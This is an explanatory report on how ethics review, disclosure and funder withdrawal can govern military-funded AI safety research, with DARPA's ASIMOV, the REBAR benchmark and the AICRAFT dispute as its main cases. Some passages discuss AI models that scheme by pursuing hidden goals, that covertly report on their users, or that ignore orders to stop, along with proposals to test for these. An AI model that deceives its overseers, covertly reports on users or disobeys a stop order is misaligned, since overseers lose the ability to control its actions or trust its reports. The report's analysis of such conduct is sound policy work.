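# Can ethics review, disclosure and funder withdrawal govern military-funded AI safety research?

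## What is military-funded AI safety research, and how does the money reach universities and companies?

Military-funded AI safety research studies or tests whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are reliable, controllable, lawful or ethical to use, with money from a military or other defence body. University laboratories, arms manufacturers, software firms and independent institutes do this work, often in mixed teams. The best-known funder in the United States is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik to guard against technological surprise. DARPA reports that the President's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $5.039 billion for the agency, about 1.5% of the roughly $343.7 billion that the Department of War lists for research, development, testing and evaluation.

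The US administration has called the Defense Department the "Department of War" since September 2025, and the new name now appears on official documents such as the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. Most of the regulations, directives and contracts that govern military research predate the change and carry the earlier name.

Whether a project falls under the definition depends on who pays for it and what question the researchers are trying to answer, not on what others later do with the results. A military-funded study of whether a drone can tell a tractor from a missile launcher counts, regardless of whether its readers want to keep drones away from farms or sell more drones. Most military work on AI falls outside the definition. Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's information office, estimated in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a public interview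 at the Washington think tank CSIS, that about 70 per cent of the agency's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some way. Only some of those programmes study whether the AI can be trusted.

### Three kinds of work

Some of the research is technical work on reliability and alignment, which means getting a system to act as the people responsible for it intend. Turek's example was GARD, a DARPA programme on attacks that deceive AI systems. An attacker who knows how an image classifier works can design a sticker that makes the classifier mistake a tank for a school bus, or a stop sign for a speed limit sign. GARD's researchers, some working with Google staff, built defences against such attacks and released open-source tools, which DARPA also gave to the Pentagon's central AI office. Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, concerns algorithms whose decisions match those of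 trusted humans in situations with no clearly correct answer.

Other research covers the ethics and law of military AI, such as what the laws of war require of a machine that selects targets, or who is responsible for its mistakes. The Pentagon has funded research on the ethics of robotic soldiers for more than a decade, according to *Armed robots are on the horizon*, a July 2026 news report in The Spokesman-Review. Philosophers and lawyers do much of this research, though engineers are increasingly joining them.

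Another kind of research evaluates finished models, with testers studying how a system built by someone else behaves. A recent DARPA funding topic calls for a testbed that relies only on the questions put to an AI system and the answers it returns. Testers would place the system in auctions and markets and observe whether it deceives or cooperates, so nobody would have to decide beforehand which traits are "harmful".

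These categories overlap. Designing a benchmark for ethical behaviour is ethics work, testing a system on it is evaluation, and training a system to do well on it is engineering. DARPA's largest public project on the ethics of autonomous weapons spans all three.

### ASIMOV

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes a program to measure how ethically difficult a given military use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is to perform in it. Contractors were to sketch a scale of "autonomy readiness levels", based on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to grade how mature an invention is. The new scale was to incorporate the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons as the test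 case because it reasoned that a benchmark that can handle the hardest case sets the highest bar.

The plan sets numerical targets for the benchmarks. "Coverage" is the share of scenarios a benchmark can assess, so one that handles 800 out of 1,000 has 80 per cent coverage. The target is 80 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent in the second. "Repeatability" is the share of near-identical scenarios that get the same score, with targets of 68 and then 95 per cent. Going by DARPA's worked examples, a benchmark could meet both targets and still be consistently wrong about ethics. A government test team and an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications are responsible for judging whether it is.

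In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced that it had awarded seven contracts to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia. The agency stressed that the programme does not build weapons or design algorithms for autonomous systems. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

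Only one of the seven winners of this American funding is a university, UNSW in Australia. UNSW (2025) described its award as a multi-year contract shared with academics at Arizona State University. Deane-Peter Baker of UNSW Canberra's school of humanities leads the project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* lists law, computing, psychology and life sciences among the participating departments.

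Testing a weapon and improving one are harder to separate than DARPA's list of what ASIMOV is not would suggest. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), all of UNSW Canberra, ask how a simulated test should weigh "force protection" against "proportionality", the legal requirement that expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the military gain. They let the statistics of the simulation set the weights, since nobody can consult a human commander on each of thousands of simulated decisions. In a made-up example, weights from the data alone ranked the first of two scenarios as the better place to use the weapon, 9.94 to 8.92. When the researchers added a human expert's prior opinion, proportionality took 93 per cent of the weight and the ranking flipped, 4.77 to 9.86. They also point out that an autonomous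 system could run the same method internally before deciding whether to fire, which would make the test method part of the weapon. The researchers credit the US Defense Department without naming ASIMOV, so the money may have come from elsewhere, but the subject is the same.

ASIMOV was planned to run for 24 months, with the second year at DARPA's option. In January 2026, DARPA's page for the programme had no notice of closure and no mention of the second year. CoVar's contract dates from October 2024, so a full run would end about now, in the autumn of 2026. ASIMOV's hardest scenarios include engagement decisions that must conform to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Spokesman-Review reported in July that the department was rewriting its policies on such weapons under a presidential order, so the benchmarks may end up measuring readiness under rules that no longer apply.

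### One award, from call to laboratory

The funding is easiest to trace in the case of Kitware, a software company in New York State. DARPA published its call for proposals on 25 January 2024, with short abstracts due in February and full proposals by 28 March. Reviewers were to give scientific merit the most weight, then the contribution to DARPA's mission, then cost. In December Kitware (2024) announced that it had won $3.9 million and would lead a team that included five other firms and the University of Pennsylvania. The announcement does not give a figure for the university's share.

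The academic side of the award became visible in May 2026, when *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) described a benchmark for the ethical readiness of autonomous systems. Diller works at Pennsylvania, and the senior author at Kitware is the ASIMOV project's principal investigator. The paper acknowledges DARPA without naming the programme, but the team and vocabulary match Kitware's ASIMOV project so closely that the connection is hard to doubt. One author is at Texas A&M, which was not on Kitware's original list of universities.

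REBAR divides the Pentagon's five principles into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, then 135 "observables" that software can read from a simulation's logs, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for a simulator, and other software generates thousands of variants with more rain, thicker fog or more bystanders. Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone passes or fails it. REBAR cautiously rates a trial only as difficult as its easiest condition, so a drone that finds its vehicle through thick fog on a dry day gets credit only for the dry day.

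A less appealing choice is to leave failed observables out of the difficulty score and count them only in a separate confidence figure. In one worked example, a system passes every test in its first run and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. In its second run it fails the easiest test and scores 50 with about 66 per cent confidence. Diller and colleagues defend the method because it tracks successes and failures independently. Anyone who reads both numbers will interpret the result correctly, but a procurement officer who reads only the difficulty score will mistake a failure for an improvement.

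The team tried REBAR on a simulated quadcopter with orders to find and report military assets such as a mobile radar. Across 215 scenario configurations, the quadcopter recognised objects well and had a high rate of mission success. It was poor at holding back from marking targets near civilians, even in easy conditions, and Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely. They were able to publish this useful but unflattering result. However, the test covered five of the 43 attributes and used a simple program they had written themselves, so no contractor's product was at stake.

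### The conditions that travel with the money

What researchers may do with military funding depends partly on the budget category it comes from, the legal form of the award, and whether they hold that award directly.

US defence budgets divide research funding into numbered stages. Basic research (6.1) studies how things work without a particular product in mind. Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognised military need. Advanced technology development (6.3) builds and tests components and prototypes. The budget codes show these stages. DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), a budget exhibit, labels element 0601101E as basic research. The codes in *Information & Communications Technology* and *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, two entries in HigherGov's commercial copy of the budget, begin with 0602 and 0603 respectively. A mathematician proving limits on what a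 neural network can learn would normally draw on 6.1 funding, and a team adding a safety monitor to a prototype drone would normally draw on 6.3.

The legal form of an award depends mainly on what the government expects in return. Under a 1977 statute, an agency uses a *procurement contract* when it is buying something for its own use, and a *grant* when it is supporting work for a public purpose and does not expect to be much involved. A *cooperative agreement* is like a grant, except that the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. Congress also allows the Defense Department to use a fourth form, the *other transaction*, for research and prototypes. It is exempt from most of the ordinary procurement rules, and the parties negotiate many of the terms that a contract would fix in advance.

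In 2026 the department awarded $150 million for basic science to 20 university teams at 57 institutions, or about $7.5 million per team over five years, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The scheme supplements grants to individual investigators, and its broad aim is to produce knowledge. DARPA's ASIMOV program, by contrast, offered only procurement contracts or other transactions. DARPA was buying a benchmark, and it required monthly reports, quarterly reviews and deliverables by fixed dates.

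Pennsylvania's researchers joined as part of Kitware's team, so their funding is a subaward, which is money that a main contractor or grantee passes on to another institution. (Under a procurement contract, the usual word is subcontract.) Some federal clauses require the main contractor to include the same terms in its agreements with others, and a prudent contractor adds more because it answers to the government for its partners' failures. ASIMOV has a guide to "controlled unclassified information", material that is not secret but needs protection. Everyone with access to such material, at a university or a company, must follow the Pentagon's handling rules. The university may have no direct way to contest these conditions with the funder. A company can also work for more than one main contractor. Duality AI (2025), which makes REBAR's simulator, announced that it was working for both Kitware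 and CoVar, two of ASIMOV's seven main contractors.

### Fundamental research

"Fundamental research" is the most valuable status a project can have for a university. The term goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was obtaining military technology from open American science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary work and from industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify them rather than restrict them without classification.

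The Defense Department has since tied the idea of fundamental research to its budget categories. Under a 2010 memorandum, contracted research counts as fundamental if it is funded with 6.1 money, wherever it takes place, or with 6.2 money and done on a campus. The exception is rare cases in which the work would probably disclose performance characteristics of military systems that are unique and critical to defence.

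The ASIMOV call invokes that exception almost word for word. DARPA wrote that it expected either that proposers doing fundamental research could not meet the programme's goals or that pursuing those goals would carry a high likelihood of such disclosures, so contractors would need its permission to publish. Proposers could argue otherwise, but the government kept "sole discretion" to decide. It also allowed that a subawardee's work might be fundamental even if the main contractor's was not, or the reverse, so two laboratories on one team can work under different rules. Eleven months later, DARPA promised that the work "will be public". The two statements are compatible because DARPA can approve publication, and REBAR did appear with a line approving it for public release. But publication that depends on DARPA's approval is not the openness that NSDD-189 describes.

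### Three mechanisms and four tests

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it can start. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and the British call it a research ethics committee. Boards exist to protect participants, such as volunteers in a drug trial or soldiers who answer a questionnaire about trusting a robot. REBAR's published experiment put a simulated drone among simulated bystanders, so it is not obvious what an ethics board would have had to review.

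Disclosure means telling the public who pays for what, through acknowledgements in papers, press releases, university registers and government spending records. ASIMOV's funding is fairly well disclosed by the standards of military research, but tracing it still takes some work. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded CoVar an $8 million contract on DARPA's behalf, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The laboratory's Munitions Directorate announced the contract, so a reader searching for DARPA's ethics contracts would have to know to look there.

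Funder withdrawal means that a funder ends its support, refuses to renew it or threatens to end it. ASIMOV was set up so that DARPA could decline to fund the second year, drop a contractor after the first or shrink a contractor's role, using the numerical targets as grounds. Of the three mechanisms, withdrawal has the most immediate effect, and the funder controls it. The reverse is recipient refusal, in which a researcher, university or company turns the money down or limits what it will do in return. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a campaign group's commentary, recounts how the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and how the defence secretary then ordered that the company be labelled a supply chain risk.

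These arrangements differ widely, but they can be compared on four questions. They are whether the work comes before the overseer (coverage), whether the overseer can see what it needs to see (information), whether it is free of the funder (independence), and whether it can stop or change the work (authority). Doing well on one does not make up for failing another, since a fully informed overseer can do nothing without authority, and a powerful one cannot act on work it never receives.

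ASIMOV's advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications is a good test case because DARPA designed it for this work. Its coverage is good, since its remit spans the whole programme. Its access to information also looks good, because the plan is for the group to attend meetings with the contractors, comment on how they break down military values, and review the results of each round of tests. Its independence is less clear. In its call, DARPA describes the group as independent but also as "contractor-led", and DARPA itself was to recruit it. The agency did not intend to create a formal advisory committee, the kind whose meetings federal law generally opens to the public. The group's authority is limited to giving advice. DARPA reviews that advice, but nothing in the call obliges the agency or its contractors to follow it.

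## What can go wrong when a military pays for AI safety work?

Four things can go wrong. Someone may use the results to build a better weapon. The funder may draw researchers towards the questions it cares about, leaving others unstudied. Damaging findings may go unpublished. And officials may cite safety research as a reason to trust a system that nobody has shown to be safe.

The use of safety research in weapons is hard to spot in advance because so much of the research aims to make systems do what their operators want. A training method that makes a model follow instructions works equally well when the instruction is to attack. The UNSW Canberra researchers who built a method for weighing civilian harm in simulated tests noted that a weapon could run it before firing. An overseer who reads a proposal like theirs sees only a test, because any use in a weapon comes after the project has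 closed.

Military funding can skew which subjects get studied. This can't be seen in any single project, because every study can be honest and useful while whole subjects go unfunded. For example, ASIMOV's contractors are working out how to measure whether an autonomous weapon is ready to meet ethical demands, but a readiness scale cannot be used to decide whether armed forces should have such weapons at all.

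A funder with the right to approve publication can deliberately suppress findings, but problems can also go unreported because staff don't have time to look for them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. The Washington Times (2025) reported that his memo left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and a senior leader. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) says the office had 173 weapon programmes on its list and its staff had more work than they could handle, some of it outside their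 expertise. Staff thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO examined weapons in general, but AI-enabled weapons depend on the same office.

Trust can also be misplaced when everyone acts in good faith. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine whether testers can keep such promises. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and found eight underlying assumptions, including that a system behaves repeatably and that its objectives stay fixed. AI agents weaken all eight because they pursue goals over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and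 keep memories. A test team can therefore complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for signs of a military agenda in the Pentagon's funding calls. They began with 46,175 calls from grants.gov, the US government's public listing of grants. Of these, 9,292 came from the Defense Department, and keeping only the PDF files left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. To help choose which ones to read closely, they used a keyword search and a clustering program that grouped calls with nearly identical titles, which showed the schemes that the department reissues year after year. They also used a topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together, to divide the text into 40 themes.

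Many of the calls for "basic research" openly describe military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a scheme for individual professors, invites "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. The scheme also aims to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call to historically Black colleges and universities suggests laser sensing that could support "field artillery targeting". Another call is for basic research towards an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and also offers a path to applied funding.

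Universities value the basic-research label because it usually brings the freedom to publish. Widder and colleagues argue that it also lets researchers think of their work as unconnected to war. The funding calls support their view that the label is a poor guide to what the funder wants. It describes how far the work is from a product, and a funder can want artillery even when it pays for early-stage research.

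The calls also changed over time in a way that matters for safety research. In 2017 and 2018 officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and several calls ruled out proposals that used it. From about 2020 officials wrote as if military AI were inevitable, while listing much the same faults. Widder and colleagues call this pattern the "one small problem" caveat. An official praises a technology, admits a flaw, and asks for research to remove it. The flaw then justifies more spending on a technology that officials could have left alone because of it. In a May 2022 call for assured forms of machine learning, DARPA described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". Such a programme may well produce a safer machine, but its stated purpose is adoption, and a project that "only studies trust" is part of that effort.

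Influence ran in the other direction too. Fashionable techniques such as generative adversarial networks appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent in universities, and the researchers therefore speak of "mutual enlistment". Universities can also do some of the bending themselves. Carnegie Mellon, which drew 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department on the figures that Widder and colleagues cite, has debated where weapons research begins. In its School of Computer Science, "non-weapons" research stretched to cover an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher, because the university had not itself mounted a weapon on it. (Gururaja, who was at Carnegie Mellon, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work.)

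A funding call records what an agency hopes to buy, but not which proposals won, what the winners did with the money, or whether anyone built a weapon from the results. Widder and colleagues call their reading "indicative" and say that a study of the contracts would deepen it. For the section on battlefield AI, they searched DARPA's calls for "AI", got 101 results, and discussed those that mention battlefield use, so the study doesn't show how common such calls are. They base their claim that military relevance improves a proposal's chances on the wording of the calls, and did not compare winning with losing applications. Testing that claim would mean matching calls to awards, awards to papers, and papers to later purchases, which is slow even for a single well-publicised contract like Kitware's.

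The study is therefore good evidence of an agenda, but it only weakly supports claims about use. It also covers AI research as a whole. Safety research raises the further worry that its tests may lower the standard a weapon has to meet.

### Are AI safety tests replacing stricter military ones?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, think so. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations are replacing the assurance standards by which armed forces have long judged dangerous equipment. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

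1. A system whose failure can kill people should go into service only if its risk falls below a limit that society has accepted for that use.
2. Established military and industrial standards test a particular system, in a particular setting, against such a limit.
3. AI companies and safety organisations now use the words "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" for looser procedures that have no such limit.
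4. Military bodies accept the looser procedures as evidence.
5. So systems reach the field that the older standards would have stopped.

The demand for an accepted limit comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers should calculate risks and public institutions should decide which ones to bear. This attractive principle fits the history of civilian nuclear power better than that of nuclear weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves report Starr's remark that military organisations, like autocracies, give too much weight to the welfare of the institution and too little to that of the individual. They regret the lack of democratic backing in AI, but the military standards they want to defend may never have had it either.

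Those standards are much stricter. Safety engineers grade protective functions by "safety integrity level". At the lowest level, a function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, only 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. By a common statistical rule of thumb, to be 95 per cent sure that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. A language model that gets 95 per cent of a benchmark right, which most developers would be happy with, fails 500 times as often as that limit allows.

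Some safety and security terms have also changed meaning in AI. Red-teaming in computer security is a staged attack on an organisation's defences, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind, in its Frontier Safety Framework, uses safety cases to produce targets, when someone else should set the targets first. Specialists in safety assurance partly agree. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for omitting what happens to a system over its whole life from their safety cases, but it argues for doing safety cases properly, not for dropping them.

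General tests also miss much of what matters in war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) presents a benchmark based on the law of war and other military rules, which existing safety benchmarks for language models do not cover. Tests of 21 commercial and open-source models found large differences between them and systematic failures. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West, though perhaps they might not welcome it, because ARMOR is also a benchmark for models, and a high score on it would be weak evidence about a targeting system that uses one of them.

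The argument is much weaker on whether armed forces accept the looser tests in place of the strict ones. The main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group tasked with working out how to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In Khlaaf and Myers West's account, it took a "capabilities evaluation" approach and ended by creating a cell for rapid experimentation. They concede that there is little detail about the cell's test methods. Their examples from Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI to recommend targets despite known errors, involve under-tested systems but do not show that AI safety evaluations helped get those systems approved. The argument lacks a case in which an officer approved a named system on the strength of a general evaluation when the military's own safety standard required more.

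Some safety organisations instead want to add to the military's own testing. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), written for Apollo Research, proposes that the Pentagon add tests for scheming to its existing programme. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means pursuing goals that users did not intend and hiding it. Testers would record in advance which results they would accept. They would begin in controlled conditions, move to realistic ones with low stakes, and send any worrying behaviour back for study. Pistillo and Stix admit that no evaluation can positively show a model to be reliable, and that theirs can only find signs that it is not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes benchmarks within the Defense Department's testing, against standards that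 its purchasing authorities would set. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly ask who chose those standards, but they could not fairly call either proposal a replacement for military testing.

The Pentagon's leaders have put military testing under pressure. In January 2026 the Department of War issued an AI strategy that required its flagship projects to give a first demonstration within six months. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, the department wants vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and a Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that "we are blowing up these barriers", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers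 to Efficient AI Development*, an official news story.

Hegseth's stated reason was speed. Khlaaf and Myers West anticipated this, arguing throughout that talk of an arms race with China lowers standards. Their prediction has held up better than the mechanism they proposed, because the Pentagon was able to claim the power to waive tests without anyone first weakening the meaning of "safety".

Going back to the older methods may not work for the newest systems. An agent that remembers what it did last week is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, so 30,000 trials over a year would not all test the same system. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues more generally that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineers need. Khlaaf and Myers West have a good answer, which is that the older standard clearly requires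 keeping a system out of service if nobody can show that it meets the limit. Richard and colleagues offer a compromise in which testers make narrow claims about bounded missions, put an expiry date on the evidence, and name someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

Khlaaf and Myers West have shown how safety research could lend credibility to a dangerous system, but they have not yet shown that this has happened in a particular approval. An overseer should still ask which decision a project's results will inform, and whether those results will add to the tests already required for that decision or replace one of them.

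### The AICRAFT dispute

In early 2026, AE Studio, a company that supplies engineering teams, advertised for participants on an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work. They would join AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent), a small exploratory project funded by DARPA. The company's premise was that alignment researchers have more ideas than they have time to test. It would choose six researchers, give each a team of engineers for two weeks, and recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for three more months. Each researcher would work about four hours in total and receive $1,000. Applicants had to submit a 500-word abstract by 27 March.

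AE Studio believed AICRAFT was the first direct contact between DARPA and the alignment community. It hoped that success in the six pilots would bring in government money on a scale that charities cannot match. It expected militaries to pay because they cannot field an AI system that pursues hidden goals or behaves differently when conditions change, and it thought their need for reliable systems would drive alignment research forward.

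One reader, self-described as strongly anti-war, thought the advertisement did not belong on a forum about AI safety. The reader considered militaries about the worst actors for misuse, because they want systems that are dangerous by design, and compared the post to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with greener drilling. The company might well benefit from the attendees' expertise, but the conference does not exist to provide it. In the reader's view, aligning an AI system to a military only makes a dangerous tool obey its owner, and a safe system would need firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and to the law.

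Defenders of the project replied that AICRAFT is basic research in budget category 6.1, the same sort of science that civilian agencies fund, so anyone who rejects it needs a reason that would not also rule out basic alignment research everywhere. They also argued that the Department of War will build AI systems anyway, and that those systems will be less safe if the best alignment researchers stay away. In their view, researchers who abstain avoid personal involvement but bring about the outcome they feared. The defenders described giving AI a love of peace as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

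If the work is correctly described as category 6.1, Pentagon policy treats it as fundamental research, which answers a worry about secrecy. But the objection was about what the military wants the research for, and the funding calls that Widder and colleagues collected show that a 6.1 label settles very little about that. It was also not entirely certain that the work would be open. The advertisement left unclear who would own the code and what hurdles stood in the way of publication, and a prospective applicant asked about both. Researchers affiliated with a university or company had to be able to enter a subcontractor agreement with AE Studio, and the answers would probably depend on the terms of that agreement.

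Two recent military strategy papers also weaken the theory that armed forces need aligned AI too badly to field anything less. In its January strategy, the Department of War accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, according to Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. A later paper, which covers AI on warships and with Marine Corps units, repeats the trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The department may still be serious about funding work to improve alignment, but it has said in writing that it will not wait for the results before it fields AI.

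The objector's main point, that obedience to a military is different from safety, is stronger than the defenders allowed. Defense One (2026) reported that the January strategy requires "any lawful use" language in the department's contracts for AI services. From the customer's point of view, a model would be misaligned if it refused a lawful task that its developer found unacceptable. Pistillo and Stix want the Pentagon to test for covert whistleblowing, in which a model secretly reports what its user is doing, perhaps because the user's conduct conflicts with the rules its developer gave it. They class this as a danger to national security, which is reasonable given how often models misread a situation. But if the user were covering up a war crime, many people would not call the model's report a malfunction, and whoever pays for the test has some say in whether it counts as one.

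None of this makes the defenders' second reply wrong. A drone that ignores an order to stop endangers everyone near it, including people who wish nobody had built it.

### Taking the money or refusing it

In *The implicated scientist*, Alexandra Volokhova and Alex Hernandez-Garcia (2026), AI researchers at the Université de Montréal and the institute Mila, make a broader case for refusing military funding. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without doing direct harm or being in control. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that AI researchers fit this description because they gain grants, salaries and status from a field that armed forces have funded since the 1960s and whose methods are now used in weapons. They mean this to describe researchers' position, not to accuse them. Because even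 basic research with military funding draws universities and armed forces closer together, they advise researchers to seek civilian grants, philanthropic funding or crowdfunding where they can.

A tenured professor can turn down a military grant more easily than a doctoral student on a visa. Military research budgets are also growing outside the United States, and Canada plans to increase defence-related research and development by 85 per cent. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that universities treat accepting military money as a matter of personal preference, so the researchers who resist harm their own careers. It recommends that institutions review military grants before accepting them and protect the people who refuse.

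*The implicated scientist* treats all military work alike, which is a weakness when its argument is applied to safety research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia do not discuss research that could keep a weapon out of service, such as the Kitware team's finding that its simulated quadcopter was unfit to fly near bystanders. They advise researchers who cannot avoid military funding to examine how their work serves military agendas and to look for ways to sabotage those agendas collectively. It would be a very bad idea to apply that advice to a test of whether a drone can recognise a civilian.

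Researchers have another option besides taking DARPA's money or staying away. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, proposes that they work on arms control, including technical ways to verify that states keep their agreements. A researcher who shares the AICRAFT objector's view of militaries could do this with a clear conscience, and a defender of DARPA funding could not dismiss it as mere abstention, but the work would still need a funder.

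The dispute between the objector and the defenders depends largely on facts that neither side has. The case for taking part assumes that armed forces will field the same systems at the same pace whoever joins in. The case for refusing is stronger than the defenders think if a shortage of alignment researchers has ever delayed a deployment, but weaker if less able people would do the work instead. For six two-week pilots, the effect is tiny either way, and the dispute is about the larger programme that AE Studio hopes will follow.

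A documented case in which a military dropped or delayed an AI system because of a safety finding would considerably strengthen the case for military funding, since it would show that a bad result can stop a system. Evidence that a military had waived the relevant test would weaken that case by as much. Publication also matters, because if AICRAFT's methods are published in full, with the code, civilian developers can use them and the work is useful whatever one thinks of the Pentagon.

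Whether safety work reduces harm depends most on what commanders do with a system once they trust it more. They may use it to replace a worse one in the same job, or they may give it jobs they would never have given the old one. Suppose a new method halves the rate at which a drone strikes the wrong target. The drone will strike half as many wrong targets if the number of missions stays the same, but 50% more than before if the improvement leads commanders to fly three times as many missions.

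## What must a university ethics board review, and what falls outside its remit?

An American university's ethics board can stop a study, which ASIMOV's advisory group cannot do. But the board has this power only over research on people, and a bystander whom a drone misidentifies five years after the study is not a research subject.

The boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. People usually cite the health department's version, published online as eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. The Defense Department has its own copy, Part 219 of Title 32, according to its *Directorate of Human Research Protections* web page. The rule applies to research on people that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates, in any country, whether a university or a company does the work. It generally doesn't cover research that a company funds itself.

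A project needs a board's full review only if it is research, involves human subjects and is not exempt. The board then has to decide whether to approve it, and the rule limits what it may take into account. Three invented projects, all with Army money, show how this works:

- **The image test.** Computer scientists download 50,000 street photographs from a public website, add fog and glare with software, and measure how often a detector stops seeing pedestrians.
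- **The reservist trial.** A hundred army reservists plan supply routes with help from a language model. The researchers have secretly set it to give bad advice one time in five, and they count how many reservists follow it.
- **The labelling study.** A team pays 400 people on an online work platform to read short accounts of military strikes and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. The answers become a benchmark for the moral judgement of AI systems.

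### Is it research?

Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". All three projects qualify, because each team wants findings that hold beyond its own sample. Some safety testing falls outside the board's remit because it does not meet this definition. An engineer who tests one contractor's drone only to decide whether the Army should accept delivery may not be doing research, even if a researcher would use the same procedure.

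The definition also excludes four kinds of activity. Three are journalism and similar work about particular people, public health surveillance, and criminal investigations. The fourth, in section 46.102(l)(4), is "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions.

This exclusion covers only operational activities. It does not exempt military research in general, and Army funding does not make a university experiment operational. But if a command issued the language model to all its reservists as a working tool, and staff officers then studied the logs to see who followed bad advice, they would learn much the same things about much the same people as the university's researchers. The department could class the exercise as operational, and then no board would review it. Because the department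 is in a hurry to field new models, more of the learning will probably happen in service, where this exclusion is easiest to claim.

The agency that decides whether an activity is operational also wants the results. Department heads make the final judgement on whether the rule covers an activity, and they can waive it for whole classes of research. When they waive it, they must normally publish a notice giving their reasons, and the procedures used instead must be consistent with the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the American rules. The rule requires no such notice when an agency decides that an activity is operational.

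### Does it involve human subjects?

A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction with them, or obtains or uses their identifiable private information. Information is private only if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording, or if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, such as a medical record.

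The reservist trial clearly involves human subjects. The image test probably does not, even though its data may contain thousands of faces, because the photographs are already public and the researchers never interact with the people in them.

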